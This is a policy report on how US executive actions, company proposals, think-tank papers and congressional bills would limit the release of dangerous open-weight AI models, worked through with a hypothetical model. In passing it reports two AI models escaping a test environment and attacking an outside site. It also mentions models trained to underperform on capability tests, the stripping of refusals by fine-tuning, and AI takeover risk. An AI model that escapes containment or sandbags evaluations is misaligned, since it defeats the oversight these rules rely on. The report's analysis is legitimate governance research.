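The designation therefore mostly gives defenders a head start. They can use a powerful model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers have a similar one. The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to confirm flaws and coordinate patches. A head start would be especially valuable before an open-weight release, because the release cannot be undone. The order itself does not exclude open models. The NSA director's threshold applies to "an AI model", with no mention of how the developer distributes it.

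Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. A developer can skip the government's review, or complete it and release the model regardless of the findings.

The disclaimer, however, restricts only what the section itself authorizes, and the order's general provisions leave intact any authority that agencies have under other laws. The export directive against Anthropic followed ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that felt pressured into a supposedly voluntary review could not sue based on section 3(c) alone.

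The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators dated July 9, identified three ways a voluntary scheme could leave gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the review might be too short to find the risks, or officials might define covered models too narrowly. The briefing also noted that the order relied on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

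### The August framework

Officials finished the procedure in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), and went through it with selected companies at the White House on August 4. They have not published it, so outsiders rely on accounts from people whom officials briefed, who are working partly from memory. Axios reported that companies had seen a draft and sent back changes, but that officials did not let them scan or photograph the final document at the August meeting.

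Axios' *Scoop* reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. It added that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models once their developers have released them. Ramkumar (2026) gave a similar account in The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, based on the newspaper's own sources, and wrote that performance on cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks would decide which closed models developers should submit. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

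Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined, even for the companies involved. One source told Axios that the government was in effect relying on developers to recognize when they had made a new frontier model. Ramkumar's sources expected the review to involve OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might fall outside it. If the NSA has set a precise threshold, the companies do not seem to have been able to use it.

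Officials want models to be nearly ready for launch when they enter the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and even the developer's employees have limited access. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge. Participation is voluntary, but executives told the Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if a safety problem came up afterwards. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in comments that Nolan quoted.

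Developers of open models avoid this pressure, but some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Others did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. The reported wording leaves this unclear. The disclaimer about open models covers them only "once they've been released", and before then their weights are on the developer's servers like those of any closed model. In principle, officials could read the framework as allowing a review of Heron up to the day Millrace publishes it, though press accounts suggest that they do not intend this.

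### Why officials left open models out

The administration did not publish its reasons with the framework, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The exemption fits the administration's general policy, since Kratsios said in 2026 that its support for open models had not changed. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than Chinese competition. Submitting open models, even voluntarily, would have added to the costs of companies trying to compete with the closed ones.

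The exemption may come partly from the design of the review, which assumes that a model goes first to the government, then to a few trusted partners and only later to everyone else. Access logs and approved customer lists stop working when the weights are public. This makes the exemption convenient but not necessary. It is a reason to do the review before publication, and the GLM-5.3 release showed that an open-weight developer can give security partners early access.

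Lobbying may also explain the exemption. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, for the Daily Signal, that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, met Trump, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the August meeting. No public evidence shows that they discussed the exemption, and the administration had already favored open models for more than a year.

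Washington worried most about Chinese open-weight models, but a cooperative American framework could do little about them. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. That explains why the framework leaves out Chinese models, but not why it exempts American open models, whose developers could have attended the same meeting and accepted the same terms.

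### Whether the review now covers open models

Officials described the exemption as provisional from the start. At the August 4 meeting, they told companies they were considering whether to add open-weight models, according to Mitchell's sources. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua based on American press accounts, says that exempt open models might have to undergo review later if their capabilities made a breakthrough. The natural measure of a breakthrough would be Mythos or GPT-5.6, since the government tried to limit the release of those models.

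No extension appears to have followed by early December. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on September 10. On October 13, Conner (2026), in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, still listed which models it covers as unknown to outsiders. Officials could amend an unpublished document without telling anyone beyond the companies concerned, so the lack of an announcement is weaker evidence that nothing changed than it would be for an ordinary regulation.

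The condition may soon be met. If open models trail closed ones in cyber capability by the four to seven months that the British institute estimated, an open model would match the April version of Mythos between August and November 2026. The first to do so would probably be Chinese, and American officials would then have to decide whether to review domestic models for a capability that anyone could already download.

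They would also have to change more than the word "closed-source", because "state-of-the-art" is a relative standard. A model with the skills Mythos had in April is no longer state of the art once several stronger ones exist, but it could still break into a hospital with outdated software. Open models usually lag behind the closed frontier, so a review limited to state-of-the-art systems would miss most of them. A fixed threshold on the NSA's benchmark would cover any open model that reached it. The order allows for such a threshold, but the framework as reported does not clearly use one.

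### The September accord

Pressure for stricter rules grew over the summer as several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during testing. In the best-known case, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face. The company counted 17,600 hacking actions in five days, according to Mitchell. The August framework had no process for reporting such incidents to the public.

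On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
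- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The first layer covers biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity, which makes the accord broader than the June order. However, it sets no capability threshold and never requires a company to withhold a model. An auditor assesses whether the company's monitoring works. Millrace could measure Heron's abilities accurately, pass its audit and publish the weights the next day.

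Neither Mascellino's account of the accord nor the long extracts in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) mention open weights. The commitments apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models" with no exception for open ones, and all the signing companies except Anthropic have published the weights of some models. The accord is therefore in one respect less favorable to open developers than the August framework. But the commitments suit closed models much better, because controls on an open-weight model would have to take effect almost entirely before publication.

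Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. According to the Axios report *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

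### A secret threshold as a ceiling

There are sensible reasons to keep some of this secret. A good cyber benchmark may include unpatched flaws, and publishing them would help attackers. Developers who knew the exact tasks could also train a model to do badly on them or to score just below the threshold. The NSA director can also revise a classified threshold after consulting a few colleagues, without waiting for Congress or a public rulemaking. This addresses Kratsios's complaint that fixed thresholds go out of date.

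These reasons apply to the test questions, and perhaps to the exact score that counts as dangerous, but they are much weaker for the rest of the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors new technology, told Mitchell that officials might be right to classify the benchmark but had "no good reason to hide how the program works". Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the document is still changing. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, requested a copy under freedom of information law, arguing that final agency decisions of this kind are public records. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September a coalition of groups from left and right was asking for the document to be published.

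The secrecy would cause more trouble for open-weight developers than it does for the companies now under review. OpenAI and Anthropic talk to officials regularly and can adjust a hosted model after launch. A small laboratory that plans to publish weights has to make all the relevant choices before release, such as whether to leave exploit code out of the training data, without knowing what threshold to stay below. According to Stan, officials left most open-source developers out of the August preview, so these developers may not know whom to ask.

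Outsiders also cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike. The government restricted one model but not another that scored slightly higher on CyberGym, the only public measure. There may have been a good classified reason, but a competitor, a judge or a member of Congress could not tell that apart from favoritism. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued in Nolan's report that oversight should belong to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". She is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would move oversight to such an agency.

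A developer could accept a classified test if it got a clear answer within a fixed time. Unlike drug companies and aircraft makers, it would not know the standard it had to meet, but it would know whether its model was above or below the threshold. The June order comes close to this by letting developers ask whether a model under development qualifies. However, it sets no deadline for the reply, and the August exemption leaves open-weight developers unsure whether they can ask at all. Even if Millrace asked and the NSA replied that Heron was well above the threshold, section 3(c) would still allow the company to publish the weights immediately.

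## Ceilings proposed by companies and policy researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed mandatory federal rules within ten days of the June order. Think tanks, an open-weight developer and independent writers have also published proposals. Most of these proposals specify in some detail who should test a model, but very few specify the capability level at which a developer must keep the weights private.

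### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

The fullest proposal is the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. It covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate any of these.

The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these figures at least annually.

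Anthropic expresses the limit as a level of risk. The agency could act if the developer's risk assessment or an outside evaluator found that its models, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm "even taking active safeguards into account". Anthropic refers to California's SB 53 for the definition of a catastrophe, which is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a threshold for harm, but a tester would still have to work out which capabilities make that much harm likely. Anthropic suggests that capability might one day replace training cost in deciding which developers to cover, but it doesn't specify a level of capability for that either.

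Developers would test their own models for all four risks. With each major release, they would publish a system card describing the model's abilities and safeguards. They would also publish a broader risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports, get access to the most capable models and publish a review. Anthropic worries that companies will pick the most lenient evaluator, so it suggests that agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random.

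The framework is least definite about who could block a model, and gives lawmakers several options. The agency could fine a developer, bar it from deploying more covered models until it corrects the problem and, in extreme cases, make it restrict access to models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court for each remedy, or forbid the agency to act on its own estimate of the risk.

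The framework does not mention open weights and is poorly suited to them. Heron, Millrace's hypothetical model, took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, which is 30 times the compute threshold. But if Millrace earns $200 million a year from AI and spends $600 million on research, it meets neither financial test and could publish Heron without any evaluation. Exempting small companies makes some sense for hosted models, because a small company usually has fewer customers and can cut them off. But published weights can spread just as far from a small company as from a large one, and a company that gives its models away may never earn much from them.

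If Millrace grew enough to be covered, its assessment would depend heavily on how the evaluator read "as deployed." A careful evaluator would judge the published weights by the twelve steps that novices complete with the model stripped of its refusals. Another might use the six steps they complete with the version Millrace ships, which would credit the company for refusals that will not last.

The timing is a bigger problem. The outside evaluator reviews the developer's most recent risk report, which could be months old, and the framework does not clearly require a review before each launch. Millrace could publish Heron between reports. If the next review found the release dangerous, the agency could fine the company and delay its next model, but an order to restrict access to Heron would not affect copies people had already downloaded. According to the Institute for Security and Technology,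 a think tank, Amodei's accompanying essay proposed testing in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration. That agency certifies an airliner's design before it carries passengers, and open-weight models would likewise need review before release.

Elsewhere the framework treats uncontrolled access to weights as a serious danger, and would require developers to report the theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days as a critical safety incident. Publication gives everyone the same file, including potential thieves. The framework would be a workable check on open models if it covered any company planning to publish the weights of a model above the compute threshold and required an evaluator to test the model without safeguards before publication.

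Critics suspect a commercial motive behind Anthropic's position on open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that closed labs stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open ones, and Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accused the company of wanting to ban whatever makes open models good. The June framework gives little support to the claim of a commercial motive, since it would burden Anthropic itself but not small open developers.

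### OpenAI's mandatory test

OpenAI had announced its own plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), eight days before Anthropic. The company wanted mandatory government evaluations of the most capable models before their public release. But it argued that regulators should not decide whether a company may deploy a model, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026).

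A compulsory test would still have some value without a veto. Officials would have the result before publication, which neither the Action Plan nor the June order guarantees. They could then warn hospitals or DNA suppliers, or use any other legal powers they have. A company would also find it harder to publish a model after a federal laboratory had recorded that it was dangerous.

OpenAI's policy document *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules and Congress then builds a national framework from them. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the newsletter writer thezvi lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the models for this framework, which a stronger CAISI would enforce. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI had specified the override of state laws far more fully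 than the threshold definitions and measurement methods on which everything else depends.

OpenAI went further in September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory, "capability-based" regulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* described this as a request for capability tiers, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before deployment, and compared it to the European Union's AI Act. Congress could readily use such tiers to set a ceiling on open-weight releases.

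OpenAI had already applied a capability limit to its own gpt-oss release. The "High" thresholds in those adversarial tests came from its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal safety policy. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and noted that the experiments covered two of the framework's three categories, cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, but not AI's ability to improve itself.

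This example comes closest to a working ceiling of those here, because OpenAI set capability thresholds, removed the model's safeguards and tested it against the thresholds before publishing. But OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, and it can revise the thresholds whenever it likes. METR reviewed only the method and did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

### Release in tiers

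*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues at a Brussels think tank, proposes matching a model's degree of openness to the evidence of its safety. The paper is dated July 2025 and appeared as a preprint in February 2026. Under its proposal, most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American archive of genetic studies, give approved scientists access to medical data. Other users could run experiments on the model in a sandbox without copying the weights. Developers would not release a model that none of these tiers could make safe.

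The restricted download is the weakest of these tiers because a single careless or dishonest recipient can make the weights public. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. A sandbox avoids this problem because the weights never leave the host's servers, but researchers can do only what the host permits.

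*Beyond the Binary* proposes that government AI safety institutes set thresholds and test methods, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. One template is the scientific board that advises the international chemical weapons watchdog on whether new chemistry affects the treaty. The institutes would publish common standards, and governments would enforce them. The think tank's researchers again call for standards with clear thresholds for open release in a shorter article for Transformer, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Neither text proposes a threshold or says which models developers would have to submit for testing.

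To show why common standards matter, Özcan and colleagues compare two models from 2025. Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk and kept it closed, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. They concede that those benchmarks differ from Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests. The comparison shows that one company's caution did not stop another from releasing a model of similar general ability, though it does not show that R1 was dangerous.

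Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes weights, describes a similar approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. A release would begin with hosted access for a limited group, widen to monitored public access, and perhaps end with publication of the weights. Early access would let defenders patch their systems, and public access would reveal how people try to misuse the model while the company can still stop them. Customers could also fine-tune the model on the company's servers before it published any weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it would profit from this stage.

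The company's ceiling depends on whether a model would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose. Before publishing Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company ran its own tests and gave four outside organizations early access to Inkling. It also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, and found that they provided no new uplift on weapons or cyber tasks. The company treated the comparison with existing models as necessary but not sufficient, and also considered whether features such as image and audio input made existing dangerous capabilities easier to use.

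Inkling was an easy case because comparable or stronger models were already available to download. A model that clearly beat every open rival at finding software flaws would be a harder one. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would make it stop. It has promised a more detailed framework, and until then the company decides for itself what counts as "material".

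### Antitrust relief in exchange for open releases

All these schemes assume a developer that wants to publish its models. The Manhattan Institute's October 2026 brief, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, addresses companies unwilling to do so. The leading American labs keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. They have also asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbor, which would protect them from liability when they cooperate against security threats such as model theft. Under the brief's proposal, labs that claim the safe harbor would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

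The proposal would apply only to companies that choose to claim the safe harbor. Those companies would not have to publish a model until it passed the evaluation. Millrace, which has no plans to cooperate with its rivals, could forgo the safe harbor and publish Heron without passing the evaluation.

The trade would also give companies an unusual incentive to skew their test results, and evaluators would have to watch for this in both directions. A developer that wants to publish has a reason to make its model look weak, while a closed lab that would rather keep selling access has a reason to make its model look dangerous, because a failed evaluation would excuse it from giving the weights away.

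The labs' request has a reasonable basis. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argued that a proposed bill would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. But the administration appears hostile. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported on a bid for a much broader exemption, which would let the companies coordinate a slowdown in AI development. The trade partly answers the "moat-digging" complaint, which is that the companies are protecting their business from competitors. Once a lab published its weights, any hosting company could sell access to the model, and the Manhattan Institute expects this competition to push prices toward the cost of computing.

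### Whether a strong open model could ever pass

In July, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), two fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned in *The Next Mythos Moments* that powerful open models might be unable to pass a fair test. Officials reviewing a closed model are partly reviewing its safeguards. Because attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, the fellows wrote, the threshold for releasing such a model "may be prohibitively high".

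If a regulator applied the same ten-step threshold to all models, Heron would pass as a hosted service but fail as a download. To pass as a download, Millrace would have to make the underlying model worse at the dangerous task rather than improve its refusals.

Dangerous biological knowledge may be separable from a model's other abilities. Thinking Machines suggests that much of it consists of specific protocols and results that a model learns from particular documents, which a developer could leave out of the training data. The company calls this an open question, because a model that reasons well might work out what it never read. Cyber skills look harder to separate. Leicht and Phillips-Robins observe that advanced hacking ability emerges when developers train models to be software engineers. If so, a strict cyber ceiling could eventually block every top open coding model, a far greater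 loss than a few withheld biology tools.

They do not recommend a prohibitive bar. They worry that officials frightened by a powerful open model, and unable to evaluate it, will stop its release. They think national security agencies could easily persuade political leaders that a clampdown was the only choice, possibly one that also covered models running on American servers. To avoid this, they want CAISI to expand its team now and develop tests for open models that assume the built-in safeguards will fail. They propose no specific threshold, and expect reviews to be voluntary at first because Congress seemed unlikely to pass a major AI bill in 2026.

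The August exemption makes a sudden crackdown look less likely than it did in July, but officials could still face the situation the article describes.

Nobody can yet say how many of today's open models a ceiling would block, because developers have done little of the testing that would show which models could pass. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND publication, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to the particular risks of open weights and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

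A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that companies should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights, and that any permanent federal program should explicitly include open models. If "acceptable" means the same level of remaining risk for everyone, this proposal has the same problem as Heron.

### Explicit levels

The most explicit capability levels come from an online forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its author worries mainly about AI systems escaping human control, and argues that open release will probably do more harm than good once models can make AI algorithms progress about 1.5 times as fast, or can replicate and adapt on their own. The author is somewhat less certain about a third level, at which models significantly accelerate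 research into biological weapons.

The post also considers a lower level, at which a model significantly helps amateurs make known biological weapons. It estimates that open models this capable would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. The post puts COVID's death toll at about 30 million and the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1 percent a year. Exactly 0.1 percent would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the 100,000 estimate requires roughly three times that probability or some much deadlier outbreaks. The author stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

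Even so, the post advises people who worry most about losing control of AI not to campaign against releases at this lower level, because open weights let outside researchers study how to make AI safe, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 percent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On those numbers, open models would make up for the deaths they are estimated to cause in a year if they reduced the larger risk by one part in 16,000. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely would need to expect a much larger research benefit.

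One commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If that is still true, developers could provide most of the research benefit without publishing their strongest weights. The author agreed that the benefit was uncertain and said it would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, as a sandbox tier would. The author does not endorse releases above the lower level either, calling them "unilateral and aggressive" unless an impartial, legitimate third party has made the decision.

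*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), a proposal aimed mainly at Chinese models, leaves the government to set the level of any ceiling. It describes four classes of American response to biological risk from open weights, three of which would apply only if the government concluded, for instance after standardized tests, that the risk was unacceptable.

Only the forum post and OpenAI's policy for its own models name capability levels at which a developer should reconsider publishing the weights, and only the post gives a number for one. Thinking Machines compares each model with existing open ones, and Anthropic's framework defines an amount of harm. The Manhattan Institute would allow release only after a model passes an evaluation. *Beyond the Binary* calls for thresholds and the Lawfare article calls for better tests, but neither sets a level.

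| Proposal | Trigger | Line | Test | Decider | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 10^25 operations, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Significant risk of catastrophic harm, with safeguards counted | Developer's own tests and an independent evaluator's review | Agency, possibly through a court | Fines, a block on further models, limits on deployed ones |
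| OpenAI, federal blueprint | "Most capable" models | Left largely undefined | Mandatory federal evaluation before release | Developer | No power to block release |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss release | Plan to publish weights | Company's "High" thresholds | Malicious fine-tuning; METR reviewed the method | Developer | Set by company policy |
| Özcan and colleagues | Not specified | Thresholds for safety institutes to set | Common standards for specific threats | Developers, with governments enforcing standards | Public, verified, sandboxed or no release |
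| Thinking Machines | Plan to publish weights | Material risk beyond existing open models | Internal, external and fine-tuned testing | Developer | Model stays at a more restricted stage |
| Manhattan Institute | Claim to the antitrust safe harbor | Pass on a risk evaluation | Independent risk evaluation | Independent evaluators | No duty to publish until the model passes |
| Leicht and Phillips-Robins | Not specified | Not specified | CAISI tests that assume safeguards fail | Voluntary review at first | Left to later legislation |
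| *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* | Not specified | About 1.5 times faster AI progress, autonomous replication, or much faster bioweapons research | Company evaluations open to outside scrutiny | Not specified | Weights stay private |

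## Bills in Congress and how they treat open weights

Most of the proposals from companies and researchers would have no legal force unless Congress enacted them. Several members of Congress have drafted bills that would make developers test their strongest models or let officials stop a release. A bill's effect on open models depends largely on how it defines "deploy", because the main duties begin when a developer deploys a model. Developers would have to meet those duties before publishing weights only if the bill counts publication as deployment.

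Three bills with published texts vary widely in how they treat open weights: the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) and the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). None of them sets a capability level above which a developer must keep the weights private.

| | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
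| Sponsors | Senators Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Representatives Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Representatives Lieu (D) and Moran (R) |
| Introduced | September 29, 2025 | July 23, 2026 | July 23, 2026 |
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million of computing |
| Test | Classified testing at the Energy Department | Developer's own, plus licensed private evaluators for the largest companies | None before release |
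| Who can stop a model | Nobody, on the strength of a test result | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Homeland Security secretary, after an incident |
| Does publishing weights count? | Yes, expressly | Yes, in effect | Not clearly |
| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
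| Latest status | Sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 | Trahan has revised it without Obernolte | Lieu sought passage by the end of 2026 |

### Licensing ideas of 2023 and 2024

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published a short framework for an AI law in September 2023. It proposed that an independent oversight body license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. The framework did not address open release, even though the senators knew about the risks of losing control of weights. They had written to Meta that June about the leak of its LLaMA model.

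In April 2024, a group of senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, proposed a framework that would require developers to get a license before releasing a frontier model. The license would also determine how widely a developer could share the model, so officials could approve a low-risk model for open-source release and restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. This would have worked as a ceiling on open weights, although the senators did not define the levels of risk.

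Senator Mitt Romney and several colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December 2024. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill expired when that Congress ended weeks later, and Romney retired.

### The Risk Evaluation Act: a compulsory test with no pass mark

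Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, the Risk Evaluation Act, replaced licensing with compulsory testing. It defines "deploy" to mean "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" an advanced AI system "outside the custody of the developer", and expressly includes "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system".

The bill does not define "open-source". Most companies that publish weights withhold their training data and code, so a company might argue that its model is not open source and falls outside the definition. That argument would probably fail, because publishing the weights still releases the system outside the company's custody.

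The bill prohibits anyone from deploying a covered system without first meeting two conditions. The developer must participate in a testing program, which the Energy Department would set up within 90 days of enactment. It must also give the department whatever materials it needs for the program, which may include the code, training data and weights. The fine for violations is at least $1 million a day.

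The department would test for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and attempts by an AI system to deceive its operators. They also include significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets, which no laboratory test of a single model could easily measure. Red teams, the testers who play the attacker, would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated malicious actors. Their methods would have to match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques (ways around a model's refusals) that officials expect in the real world. The bill does not mention fine-tuning, which matters more for an open model, but the department could include fine-tuning in its tests because it could demand the weights.

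The test results would not affect the developer's right to publish. Heron, the hypothetical model from Millrace, took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, so the bill covers it. Millrace enrolls and supplies the weights, and the testers report that novices complete twelve of the twenty steps once the refusals are removed. Millrace has complied with the law by participating, so it can publish Heron. It may not have to wait for the report, because the bill does not define "participate" or require the department to finish its tests before release. Officials might still try to interpret "participate" as requiring developers to wait.

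The bill would postpone the decision on a ceiling. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing based on the test data. In 2024, NTIA recommended the opposite order, choosing thresholds first and then checking whether the evidence crossed them. Collecting data first would better inform the thresholds, but developers could publish weights during the year or more that Congress spent waiting for the plan and debating it.

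The bill might also cover many people who never trained a large model. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce, but it does not define how much modification is substantial. A startup that downloaded Heron, retrained it extensively for legal work and published the result might have to enroll its own version or pay at least $1 million a day. The threat of penalties would deter companies with known addresses much more than people who anonymously post copies with the safeguards removed.

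The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Nearly a year later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI legislation.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists provisions on subjects as varied as AI-related layoffs and liquid cooling for data centers. Its frontier-model provisions relied on disclosure and auditing. Developers would publish a report on each new model before or when deploying it. Those with over $500 million in revenue would also publish a safety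 framework and hire a licensed "independent verification organization", a private evaluator, to assess it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that these requirements closely followed state laws in California and New York and a bill awaiting signature in Illinois. The draft would also have overridden for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. State and federal attorneys general could sue to enforce the reporting duties, but neither the summary nor the Forum's comparison describes a power to block a dangerous model.

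Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) described the bill as part of a broader framework. It went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

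Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition does not mention weights, but publishing them lets others copy and modify the model. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so Millrace could send Heron to outside testers without deploying it.

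The bill's definition of "substantial modification" also affects companies that offer a hosted model first and publish the weights later. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example, provided the release makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The company would then have to publish a second report, even though the model itself had not changed. This rule is sensible because the first assessment may have relied on filters and account monitoring that would not apply to downloaded copies. The Commerce Department would write the criteria for deciding which changes are substantial.

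However, a developer may publish its report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so Millrace could post the report and the weights at the same time. Officials would then learn about the twelve-step result when everyone else did, unless they had heard about Heron some other way.

### How the FRONTIER Act would apply to Heron

The July text divides developers into three groups. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to publish the reports. A "large" developer is one that also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

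If Millrace's revenue and research spending have been steady, it has earned $600 million and spent $1.8 billion over three years, which makes it large but not very large. Parts of this bill would therefore apply to it, while Anthropic's June framework would not have covered it.

As a large developer, Millrace would have to publish a framework with its own thresholds for dangerous capability and explain how it decides whether to deploy. An outside auditor would check once a year whether Millrace had followed it. If Millrace had set its biology threshold at fifteen steps, it could publish Heron at twelve and pass the audit. Only very large developers would need a licensed evaluator to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions were good enough.

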